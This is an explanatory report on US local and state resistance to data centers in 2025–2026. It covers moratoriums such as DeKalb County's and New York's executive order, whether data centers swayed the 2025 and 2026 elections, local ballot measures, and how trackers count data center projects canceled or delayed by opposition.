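If a moratorium doesn't define "data center," it might cover a hospital's server room or miss a building that its developer calls a technology campus. Vested rights come from state law, so they protect a developer even if the moratorium has no exemption for them. But the developer may have to sue to enforce them, and the delay can be costly even if the developer wins.

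Bommarito recorded 59 data center moratoriums in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. A chart of his updated data in Davis and Olson (2026), *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, shows 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Some governments now act before any developer has applied, according to Data Center Watch (2026), *Briefing 09/24/2026*. This lowers their legal risk, because no developer has yet spent money relying on the old rules.

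Estimates of the number of local moratoriums vary widely. Duane Morris' *Local governments push back against data center development* (2026) cites a July count of 54 by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. Davis and Olson reported more than 300 in October. That same month, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) included permanent bans in its total. Small townships are easy to miss, and trackers treat proposed and expired measures differently. Bommarito may also have become better at finding moratoriums, but that probably doesn't explain a twentyfold increase in a year.

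These counts don't measure capacity, so a moratorium in a township where no developer wants to build counts as much as one that blocks a 1 GW campus. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the delayed capacity at only 2.3 GW.

### DeKalb County: a 100-day pause that lasted about a year

DeKalb County, Georgia, east of Atlanta, is an example of how a short moratorium can become longer. A developer had proposed a data center campus on about 95 acres in Ellenwood. In the summer of 2025, the county commissioners adopted a 100-day moratorium, citing diesel emissions, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible electricity rate increases. Columbia Law School dates the resolution to June 25, while Bommarito dates it to July. The moratorium was set to expire at 11:59 p.m. on October 16, exactly 100 days after July 8, so it probably took effect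 in July.

The pause was unusually broad. It stopped the county from accepting, granting or denying applications for rezonings, special land use permits, building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy, which are needed before a finished building can be used. Data centers already operating lawfully could continue. The wording could have applied to a developer who had a building permit and needed only the certificate of occupancy, but a moratorium cannot override vested rights under Georgia law, so such a developer would have had a good case.

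DeKalb County adopted its moratorium by resolution instead of ordinance. That could have invalidated it in South Carolina, but Georgia's Supreme Court has held that a truly temporary moratorium is not final legislative action and does not have to follow the full zoning procedure. Georgia also sets no statutory limit on how long a moratorium can last. The county extended its moratorium several times, eventually through June 2026.

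The extensions were predictable because permanent data center rules have to cover noise, water, generators, distance from homes and the districts where data centers are allowed, and the county must then hold hearings and vote on them. Bommarito advises governments to start drafting by the midpoint of a moratorium, which in DeKalb would have been after 50 days. He counts repeatedly extended moratoriums like DeKalb's among those most exposed to a constitutional challenge, but he considers a total of about a year defensible if the county spent the time writing rules.

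Mason, Michigan, moved from pause to permanent rules much faster. It adopted a 90-day moratorium and lifted it less than five weeks later, when it approved a new "Technology Innovation" zoning district. Mason had tied the end of the pause to the new rules, so developers did not have to wait out the full 90 days. DeKalb's approach was more common in Georgia, where almost 40 local governments had approved a moratorium by August 2026 and some ran into 2027, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

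### Maine's veto

Dillon's Rule does not limit a state legislature, because the police power belongs to the state. Lawmakers in at least 15 states had considered pauses on data centers by July 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Maine nearly became the first state to adopt one when its legislature approved a bill that would have barred permits for large data centers until November 2027.

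Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the cloud more moratoriums on data centers* (2026) reports that she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay. The town had struggled since the mill closed, and the project had strong local support. Despite the veto, Maine's towns can still adopt their own moratoriums under state law.

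### What New York's pause covers

New York has produced two moratoriums, which news reports sometimes confuse. Only Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order was in force in early December 2026. The legislature passed a broader bill on June 4, but it had still not reached her desk on December 2, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

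The table compares the bill and the order. Most details of the bill come from the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), and the exemptions come from Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. The details of the order come from Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) and Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

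| | Responsible Data Center Development Act | Executive Order No. 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed June 4, 2026; unsigned | In force since July 14, 2026 |
| Size threshold | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What it pauses | New state environmental permits | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| Length | One year | Until the state completes an environmental review |
| Main exemptions | Projects already under construction; permit renewals and modifications | Applications complete before July 14; sites used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medicine or education |
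| Other measures | Separate electricity and water rates, local hearings, community payments, labor standards | Studies of grid costs and water use; a framework for community investment |

Hochul described the order as lasting about a year, but its text contains no deadline. The order ends when the Department of Public Service, the agency that oversees utilities, submits its final review of data centers' effects on energy, water, air and nearby communities. The agency could therefore extend the pause by taking longer to finish the review.

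The order is much narrower than a ban on construction. It freezes only "discretionary" state permits, which officials may refuse after weighing the circumstances. A project that needs only routine registrations, or coverage under an existing general permit, can still go ahead. The order does not affect local permits, so a town may still approve a data center, but the project cannot proceed if it also needs one of the frozen state permits.

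A developer could also plan a site below 50 MW, which Davis Polk suggests its clients consider. Dividing a larger campus into 49 MW buildings would not work, because the order counts facilities on the same or adjoining sites together. But a company could build on sites that do not adjoin if it could find enough land and grid connections. The bill's lower threshold would make this strategy less attractive.

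Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to*, reported that Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work, while an order could take effect immediately. Politics may also have mattered, since Hochul was running for reelection while utility bills were a major issue. She had earlier said that municipalities should make these decisions. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, opposed the statewide pause, arguing similarly that local governments should be free to make deals with technology companies.

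The order is stronger than the bill in one respect, because it ties its pause to a completed review. Anna Kelles, a state assembly member who supports the bill, welcomed that link in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*. The bill would pause permits for one year but allow a year and a half for the state's environmental report, according to News From The States, so permits could resume before the report was finished. However, the bill's other requirements would outlast its pause, and a later governor could not repeal a statute as easily as an executive order.

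When Hochul signed the order, data centers had requested nearly 12 GW of connections to New York's grid. Few of the largest data centers had been built in the state. Davis and Olson cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the order has delayed nearly 1 GW.

### Texas and Pennsylvania: the grid connection and the price of power

A state can also slow data centers by delaying their grid connections, without changing their building or environmental permits. In August 2026, Texas held up connections to its grid during an audit ordered by Governor Greg Abbott. By the end of October, the audit was adding months to the wait for a connection, according to Davis and Olson. The measure can delay a data center that has every local approval, and it applies even in counties without zoning power, such as Hill County. A developer that generates its own power would be less affected.

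Such a measure might end as an earlier freeze in Ohio did. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new connection requests from very large users in 2023 and resumed in 2025 under revised terms. A grid operator that faces far more requests than it can serve has a practical reason to pause them, even if it doesn't oppose data centers. In Texas, most of the 410 GW of requests are probably speculative, so an audit could help serious projects if it removed speculative ones from the queue.

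Pennsylvania's towns cannot adopt moratoriums, but the state has considered new conditions on how data centers buy electricity. House Bill 1834, which had moved to the state Senate by May 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), would create a separate class of utility rates for data centers of 25 MW or more. A separate rate class is the basis of a large-load tariff. The bill would not stop companies from building data centers, but it could ease the worry about higher bills that leads many residents to ask for a moratorium.

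### Can a state or the federal government override local limits?

A state can withdraw the power it has given to its local governments, as West Virginia did for data centers in 2025. Its law prevents counties and cities from enforcing any ordinance, including zoning, noise and lighting rules, that limits a state-certified "high impact" data center. The state building code still applies. Bommarito points out that the legislature removed local rules without adopting comprehensive state standards on noise, water or the environment. Residents near a certified data center could not get their county to enforce low-frequency noise limits like those Prince William County is considering.

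Removing local control can also backfire. Arkansas limited local regulation of cryptocurrency mines in 2023, then restored some local authority in 2024 after complaints about noise. A federal court then blocked those changes. Michigan took a milder approach to wind and solar farms, which local governments still control if their rules meet state standards. No state had applied that model to data centers by April 2026. It would probably provoke less opposition than West Virginia's law, since a town could still regulate noise and distance from homes, though it could not use those rules to exclude every project.

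The federal government has so far relied mostly on pressure. President Trump has warned states not to regulate the AI industry, arguing that regulation would harm job growth and help China. His warning does not override zoning ordinances or state permit rules, but Congress could pass a law that does, as it did in 1996 when it limited local control over cell towers. WilmerHale expects developers to argue in court that existing federal law already overrides some moratoriums, but considers such cases too dependent on their facts to offer much certainty to projects already under way.

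Some bills in Congress would add restrictions instead. One would pause large AI data centers nationwide. Another, by Republican Representative Robert Bresnahan, would make federal tax credits for data centers depend on a community benefit agreement, a contract committing a developer to provide things like local jobs or infrastructure.

### Is a pause useful?

The best argument for a moratorium is that it lets a government set rules once, before developers have acquired rights under the old ones. *Getting Data Centers Right*, by NYLCV, an environmental group that supports New York's order, contrasts this with reacting to each project separately. A board that considers each application alone may also approve too many data centers before it notices that their combined demand exceeds a town's water supply or a utility's spare capacity.

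A pause also gives local officials more bargaining power. Developers may accept stricter noise limits or pay for infrastructure to resume their projects sooner. But they may also withdraw. In Howell Township, Michigan, the developer of a proposed $1 billion campus linked to Meta withdrew its rezoning request after the township adopted a six-month moratorium. Opponents would count that as a success, but a township that wanted the tax revenue on better terms would get neither.

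Brookings, a think tank, accepts that pauses can give communities time but argues that they do not replace oversight. Moratoriums do not affect data centers already operating or under construction, and demand for computing will continue when the moratoriums expire. Brookings wants governments to require more information from developers and to protect electricity customers through binding rules instead of voluntary pledges. It also warns that long or broadly written bans could harm the digital economy.

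Supporters of New York's pause want many of the same rules as critics of moratoriums, and the two sides disagree mostly about whether governments will use the time well. More than a third of the texts Bommarito analyzed did not state an intention to study the issue. A small township may have no planning staff to do a study, and its residents may prefer a permanent ban to better rules. Regional planning bodies could help by preparing model ordinances on noise, water and backup power, so that each township doesn't have to write its own in six months.

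## Did data centers decide elections in 2025 and 2026?

Some local officials lost their seats over data centers, and in 2026 voters sided against data centers in almost every local ballot measure. There is much less evidence that the issue decided statewide races. Democrats who wanted to pause data center construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia in November 2026, but that was in a national landslide, and they might have won without the issue. In the 2025 elections, campaigns focused more on electricity bills than on data centers themselves.

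### Georgia's utility commission

The most direct vote on electricity in November 2025 was for two seats on the Georgia Public Service Commission. Voters across the state elect its five members, who set the rates of Georgia Power, the state's largest utility. The commission also decides which power plants the company may build at customers' expense and sets the terms on which it may serve data centers. The commission has no power over zoning, so it cannot stop a county from approving a data center.

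Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard each won about 63% of the vote and beat Republican incumbents by about 25 points. Republicans had controlled the commission for three decades. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes the effect of data centers on utility bills as a contentious issue in the campaign.

But Georgians had other reasons to be angry about their bills. The commission had approved six increases in about three years, including some to pay for fuel and two nuclear reactors that were years late and far over budget. Those costs had little to do with data centers, although candidates could argue that building power plants for data centers would raise bills again. Turnout was also low, and city elections in Atlanta brought out Democrats, but statewide races in Georgia are usually close, so a 25-point margin was probably too large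 for turnout alone to explain.

### Bills or data centers?

Power bills were also an issue in the governors' races in Virginia and New Jersey that month. In Virginia, Democrat Abigail Spanberger said data centers should pay their fair share of energy costs, and won by about 15 points. In New Jersey, Democrat Mikie Sherrill promised to freeze electricity rates, and won by about 14 points. Heatmap found that campaigns in both states and in Georgia argued often about rising bills and new AI infrastructure.

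Data centers were more to blame for bills in New Jersey than in Georgia, because New Jersey is in the PJM grid region, where they had contributed to a jump in capacity prices in June. But most of those data centers were in other states. A New Jersey voter could be angry about a bill without living near a data center or having an opinion about one.

The distinction matters because the two complaints call for different policies. People angry about bills may accept a data center that pays its full costs, but people angry about noise or lost farmland probably won't. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a September 2025 Heatmap poll in which 44% of Americans supported building data centers and 42% opposed it. With the public so evenly divided, opposition to data centers is unlikely to explain such large victories two months later. Just after the elections, Fortune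 (2025) noted that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with data centers in mind.

By 2026, candidates were explicitly blaming data centers for high electricity bills. One Texas ad opened with someone asking a chatbot about their electricity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Brookings cites, 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. As a result, complaints about data centers became harder to separate from complaints about bills in the 2026 results.

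### The local ballot measures

Local ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters think of data centers, because they concern only data centers. Voters decided six of these measures in 2026 before the November election and favored limits every time, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election reference site Ballotpedia.

Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted in April to require public approval before the city creates another large tax-increment district, which uses the future property taxes from a development to pay for its infrastructure. The referendum could not stop a Vantage campus for OpenAI and Oracle because the city had already approved it. Monterey Park, California, went further in June, when 88% of voters supported a ban on data centers.

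On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 more measures. The table groups them by type, using Bonatesta's count.

| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large sites only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning for areas that had none | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
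| Public vote on large developments | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezoning of specific sites | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Rejected |
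| Permission for data centers in one area | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Rejected |
| Terms for negotiating with the developer EdgeConneX | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Rejected |
| Extra review for certain developments, including data centers | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected |

The data center industry won only in Harwood, where the developer Applied Digital was already building a large campus and voters rejected a review requirement for future projects. That result shows less support than a vote to invite a data center to a town that had none.

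The margins elsewhere were often very large. Across all the measures, 77% of voters sided against data centers (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Jessica Baker, a founder of the campaign group Conserve Ohio, told Ruddock that measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton had all passed with more than 70% of the vote.

Opponents of data centers needed a yes vote on 27 of the 40 ballot measures they won and a no vote on the other 13, so the tendency of unsure voters to vote no cannot explain these results. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), an online tracker, sorts the measures by what a yes vote would do so that readers can check for this problem.

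Nine of the 40 results against data centers were only advisory, including all seven in Illinois, but many of the binding measures were strict. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). That limit allows small data centers but rules out the campuses of hundreds of megawatts that AI companies want. Grove City will require a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 MW or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

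Voters in Piqua, Ohio, a city of about 20,000 people, approved a data center ban and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners. All three had supported a Meta data center of up to 1.4 GW (Herrera, 2026, *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem*). The ban may not stop Meta if it already has a vested right to build.

### Why these towns do not represent the country

These votes are not a random sample of American opinion. Mahoney found that citizens' petitions, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the measures. To get a measure onto the ballot by petition, residents have to care enough to organize, collect signatures and often pay a lawyer. They are most likely to do so where a developer has proposed a data center or people fear that one is coming. A town where most people welcome a data center, or have never thought about one, is much less likely to hold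 a vote.

Organizers also choose places where they expect to win. Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures, partly because residents of its cities can propose laws by petition, which many other states do not allow. Some of the measures were also not independent. In Wilmington, the same voters decided four rezonings of different pieces of land on the same day.

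For these reasons, 77% probably overstates opposition in a typical American town. In Annenberg's national poll that summer, only 61% opposed a local data center, although that poll offered a neutral answer. The gap may be smaller in Ohio. Trapnell reported that 71% favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October statewide poll by Bowling Green State University. A temporary ban is milder than most of what Ohio's towns approved, but the poll suggests that those towns were not unusual in wanting limits.

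### The 2026 races for governor

In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on data center development until lawmakers added protections for residents. Abbott had promoted the industry but became more critical of it during the campaign, a change Hinojosa called an "election time political ploy" (PBS, *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*). Less than two weeks before the vote, *Data center backlash cracks rural Texas Republican wall* (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026) reported that anger at data centers might lead some rural Republicans to vote for a Democrat.

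Georgia's next governor, Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms, called for a statewide pause on data center construction. Democrats also won a third seat on the Public Service Commission and will control it for the first time since 1996.

In Ohio, Democrat Amy Acton beat the Republican businessman Vivek Ramaswamy for governor. Data centers were also prominent in the state's Senate race, which Democrat Sherrod Brown won after making them central to his campaign and calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Build American AI, a group affiliated with the AI industry's main political fund, spent heavily in the state. Ruddock concludes that the industry's groups gained little from the millions they spent across the country.

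Some commentators gave data centers much of the credit for the Democrats' success. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) called hatred of data centers the election's clearest lesson. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) pointed to a surprise Democratic victory in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, which includes Vineland, where Nebius has its data center. But Democrats were also winning unexpected races in many other places, so this upset alone cannot show that data centers were the cause.

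### What the exit poll can show

The best evidence for these claims from voters themselves is an NBC exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Whalen 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). It shows that many voters were thinking about the issue, which Fortune could not establish a year earlier.

But the poll does not show how many votes the issue changed. A lifelong Democrat could call data centers a major factor even if they would have voted the same way regardless, and voters can call several issues major factors. The question also combined data centers with AI, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about jobs or children's safety.

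Many other factors could also explain the election results. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, listed high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party, all of which pointed to a Democratic victory, but gave data centers more weight in explaining the size of that victory. Perkins (2026), in *Rural Voters Play Decisive Role in Midterm Elections*, emphasized the war, tariffs and political corruption as issues for rural voters. Democrats gained seats in 54 state legislative chambers in 33 states, and a swing that broad would probably have reached Texas, Ohio and Georgia even if no one had proposed a data center there.

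### What the county returns can show

If data centers changed how people voted, Republicans should have lost more support in the counties that have them. Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety, tested this in 1,540 counties across 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports the results.

Counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern appeared in 25 of the 27 races for governor and Senate examined. In counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024, the gap was 2.1 points.

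Those comparisons do not account for other differences between the counties. Developers look for land near fiber lines, power and growing cities, and counties like that may have been moving toward Democrats anyway. Humans First compared strongly Republican counties with proposed data centers to similar counties without them, adjusting for past voting, population, race and how rural a county was, and found a gap of 1.1 points. This estimate is more useful, although the group warns that it shows an association and does not prove that data centers changed votes.

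Even if data centers caused the whole gap, it was small compared with the national swing. Rural counties moved more than 15 points toward Democrats between 2024 and 2026, according to a Washington Post analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Rural Voters in GOP Strongholds Helped Carry Democrats* (2026). The statewide effect would be even smaller, because many voters live in counties without a large data center. If counties with data centers cast half of a state's votes, a 2.2-point effect in those counties would move the statewide result by 1.1 points, which could change the winner only in a very close race.

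However, county comparisons could miss part of the effect. A Texan who lives far from any data center might have voted for Hinojosa because of the cost of the state's tax exemption or a fear of higher bills. If voters in every county reacted the same way, comparing counties would show no difference. The returns give little support to the claim that data centers decided the governors' races, but they cannot rule out a statewide effect.

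Humans First also found that Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1% in strongly Republican counties with large data centers, while Democratic totals showed no significant change. Most likely, some Republicans stayed home or skipped the race instead of switching parties. Republicans might win those voters back by taking a harder line on data centers.

### Local races

The evidence that data centers decided elections is much stronger for local races. A mayor or county commissioner votes on specific projects, and few people choose a commissioner because of a war or the price of gas. In Stokes County, North Carolina, two county commissioners voted to approve zoning for Project Delta, a large data center. Heatmap reported that both lost their primaries days later. The recall in Piqua and the defeats of council members in Festus, Missouri, are similarly hard to explain without the data centers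 those officials had supported.

Candidates who opposed data centers did not always win. In Kentucky's 2026 primaries, incumbents in Simpson and Meade counties who had supported halting data center projects won. But in Mason County, a first-time candidate who opposed a $1 billion data center lost the primary for judge-executive, the county's top elected office, according to WVXU's *The fight over data centers was front and center* (2026).

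Candidates who opposed data centers did worse in Laramie County, Wyoming. News From The States reported that none of the Republicans who advanced in the August primary for county commissioner were seen as opposing data centers. Several city council candidates who favored a moratorium also failed to advance. These cases suggest that the issue is most dangerous to officials who have just approved an unpopular project, and that candidates who oppose data centers in general may gain less from it.

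### What the winners can do

The governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Ohio do not take office until January 2027, so they cannot yet act on data centers. Hinojosa had urged Abbott to impose a moratorium before the legislature met, which suggests she believes a governor can act alone. A Texas governor cannot rezone land, but Abbott's audit of grid connections showed that the office can slow data centers without a new law. The governor also appoints the state's utility commissioners as their terms expire.

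The legislature would have to pass a lasting moratorium or stricter rules. Democrats won the Texas House, but Republicans kept the Senate and could block a bill. James Talarico, the state's new Democratic U.S. senator, campaigned to end the sales-tax exemption for data centers, but he will have no vote on it because it is a state exemption.

Bottoms would probably need legislation for a full construction pause in Georgia, because the state has given zoning power to its cities and counties. A more modest option would be to sign a suspension of Georgia's sales-tax exemption if legislators pass it again. The previous governor vetoed the suspension in 2024. In Ohio, Acton will have to decide whether to keep the outgoing governor's moratorium on such exemptions.

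Maine may be the easiest state in which to turn a promise into law. Governor-elect Hannah Pingree has called for a pause like the one Governor Mills vetoed in April, though legislators would still need to pass a new bill.

Georgia's new commission majority can require larger minimum bills from data centers and refuse to approve more power plants for them. It will have less control over what its predecessors approved. In December 2025, a month after Johnson and Hubbard won but before they took office, the all-Republican commission let Georgia Power add about 10 GW of generating capacity, mostly to serve data centers. The new majority could try to reopen parts of that decision, but canceling plants already under construction would be expensive, and customers might have to pay part of the cost.

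In almost a year in office, the governors elected in 2025 have mostly tried to make data centers pay more or to lower bills, without stopping construction. On her first day, Sherrill declared a state of emergency over energy costs and ordered regulators to arrange bill credits for customers. The credits help households but don't lower PJM's auction prices. Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption during Spanberger's first year but added the temporary tax on data centers' electricity.

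Barrett (2026), in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, observed that lowering gas and grocery prices would be harder than restricting data centers. Lowering electricity prices may be nearly as hard, since a pause on new data centers would not reverse rate increases that regulators have already approved. The new governors could keep a promise to stop construction and still face voters whose bills had not fallen.

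## How much capacity did opposition cancel or delay?

Local opposition ended proposals for at least 4.7 GW of data centers in the United States in 2025 and another 3.5 GW in the first three months of 2026, according to Heatmap Pro, the research service of the news site Heatmap. Most of those projects were probably years from opening, and many might never have opened anyway. Opposition has had much less effect on capacity due in 2026, though it has helped delay at least one very large project that already had a tenant.

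### What the trackers count

Three organizations publish regular totals for data center projects that opposition stopped or delayed. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts a project as blocked if an authority refuses it or the developer withdraws it under pressure, and as delayed if it is behind schedule but still active. Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Relae, the climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects that opposition stopped through a refusal, a zoning ban or a withdrawal.

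The table compares figures from Data Center Watch, Heatmap and Relae. Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* gives its value for 2025, and Fortune (2026) gives the number of projects. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter of 2026. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports Heatmap's 2025 figures, and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives its dollar totals. Relae's figures come from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

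| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Announced value | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | – |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | – |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | – |
| Heatmap | Canceled | 2025 | 25 | – | 4.7 GW |
| Heatmap | Canceled | January–March 2026 | 20 | – | 3.5 GW |
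| Heatmap | Canceled | January–September 2026 | – | $260 billion | – |
| Relae | Stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | – |

Adding the rows would count many projects more than once, because all three trackers cover the same country and overlapping periods. Each series rises steeply over time. Heatmap counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, including 21 in the second half of that year. Relae's count of 16 is up from seven in the same quarter of 2025.

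### Why the totals disagree

Delays explain much of the gap between Data Center Watch and Heatmap. In the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch counted 75 projects and Heatmap counted 20 cancellations. At least 55 of Data Center Watch's projects were therefore still being pursued in some form or had ended in a way that Heatmap did not count.

A rejected project may not count as canceled. Gizmodo reported in January 2026 that Heatmap had recorded no cancellations in Texas, although a data center in San Marcos had failed to get enough city council votes in August 2025. The developer came back with a revised plan, which is presumably why Heatmap did not count the project as canceled.

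Trackers also learn about cancellations at different speeds. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (February 2026) listed four projects canceled so far that year and four more unlikely to go ahead. Heatmap counted 20 for the full quarter, which ended several weeks later. Developers often let a project lapse without announcing it, and a tracker may find out only from a local newspaper or a withdrawn filing.

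The largest disagreement is between two trackers that both count cancellations. Heatmap put the value of projects canceled in the third quarter of 2026 at about $130 billion, twice Relae's $64 billion. Heatmap continuously surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and it acknowledges that its dollar totals are larger than other estimates. It may have found more projects, but a single campus can be worth tens of billions of dollars, so a few projects that only one tracker included could also explain the $66 billion difference.

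Some news coverage misstates Relae's longer-term total. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives the value of all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, which cannot be right if the third quarter of 2026 alone accounted for $64 billion. The intended figure was probably $271 billion. If so, Relae's total for almost three years is about the same as Heatmap's for nine months.

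Very large projects also make the dollar totals volatile, so a fall in value does not necessarily mean that opposition is weakening. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* reports that 20 projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. They averaged $4.9 billion each and made up almost two-thirds of the value Data Center Watch recorded for the whole year. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of projects was more than twice as high, at 45, but their total value was about 30% lower.

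Data Center Watch and Heatmap both sell detailed versions of their data, which mostly interest companies worried about opposition, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. This is a reason to trust their dollar totals less than their project counts, which outsiders can check against council minutes and public filings.

### Why announced dollars are not lost capacity

A project's dollar value is a poor guide to its capacity. Developers have talked of spending up to $165 billion on Oracle's 2.45 GW campus in New Mexico, or about $67 billion per gigawatt. The 1.4 GW data center in Saline Township, Michigan, costs $16 billion, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. Part of the difference probably arises because some announcements include the chips, which cost far more than the building, and some include spending planned for many years ahead.

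Relae's $64 billion could therefore represent about 5.6 GW of canceled capacity at the Michigan price or less than 1 GW at the New Mexico price. Totals in gigawatts avoid this problem, but only Heatmap provides them in the table. Those totals are also uncertain, because a developer may announce the size a campus could eventually reach when it has plans for only the first building.

The dollar totals also omit some projects. Heatmap found that developers disclose planned investment for only about 60% of data center projects, and they often give no figure for early proposals, which are the most likely to fail. Heatmap therefore considers its $260 billion total an undercount. That total may well understate the announced value of canceled projects, but it could still greatly exceed the value of what developers would have built.

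Heatmap compares the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to invest in data centers and AI in 2026. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio, almost a third, is not the share of this investment that opposition stopped. The $800 billion is one year's spending, much of it on projects already under way. The $260 billion is what developers said they would spend over the life of their projects, most of which had not begun, and much of it would not have been spent in 2026.

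Many of those projects would have failed even without opposition. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Heatmap he expected only about 10% of the projects then in development to be completed, Gizmodo reported. If the same share of the 4.7 GW canceled in 2025 would have been completed, opposition removed about 0.5 GW that developers would otherwise have built. The true figure may be higher, because residents usually fight projects that are far enough along to need a hearing, and those may be more likely to be built than the average announced project.

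Forecasters have not treated the cancellations as a reason to expect fewer data centers. In December 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF expected American data centers to reach 106 GW by 2035. It later raised that forecast to 194 GW because more projects had entered the pipeline, Latitude Media reported. The 88 GW increase is 19 times the capacity that Heatmap counted as canceled in 2025. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the new forecast, still described the United States as a very hard place to build. The forecast is also uncertain because it is based on announced projects, which may not be built.

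### What share of planned projects does opposition cancel?

In January 2026, Heatmap knew of 770 planned data centers, and residents or activists were contesting at least 99 of them, or 13%. About 40% of projects that face sustained opposition are canceled. If that rate held for all 99, about 40 projects would be canceled, or 5% of those planned.

For that month, 5% is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. The 40% rate applies to projects that faced *sustained* opposition, and some of the 99 may have faced only a petition or one angry meeting. But the calculation leaves out projects that residents had not yet discovered. Many of the 770 had not reached a public hearing, and some of those would attract opponents later.

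By the fall, the canceled share was almost certainly higher. Heatmap's October survey found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled. If residents were still contesting only 13% of projects, that would raise the canceled share to about 6%. But opposition had spread widely since January, and Heatmap estimated that roughly $1 trillion of planned investment faced it. If residents were contesting a quarter of planned projects and half of those were canceled, the canceled share would be about 12%.

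The result also depends on which projects count as planned. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* covers 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, that are due to begin construction between 2026 and 2030. Forty cancellations would be 1.3% of those projects, but the $260 billion canceled in the first nine months of 2026 is almost 9% of their value. One likely reason is that larger projects attract more opposition. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026) cites a February estimate of $1.7 trillion for planned projects, which would make the share by value 15%.

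Data Center Watch's figures can overstate how often opposition stops projects, because they include delays and can leave out projects that nobody protested. The 45 projects it counted as blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 amounted to more than half of the large projects it began tracking that quarter. But it may have missed many unprotested projects, since a group that watches for opposition is more likely to notice a project once residents object. A year earlier, it found that opponents had blocked or delayed 66% of the projects they protested, a figure that excludes every project that nobody protested.

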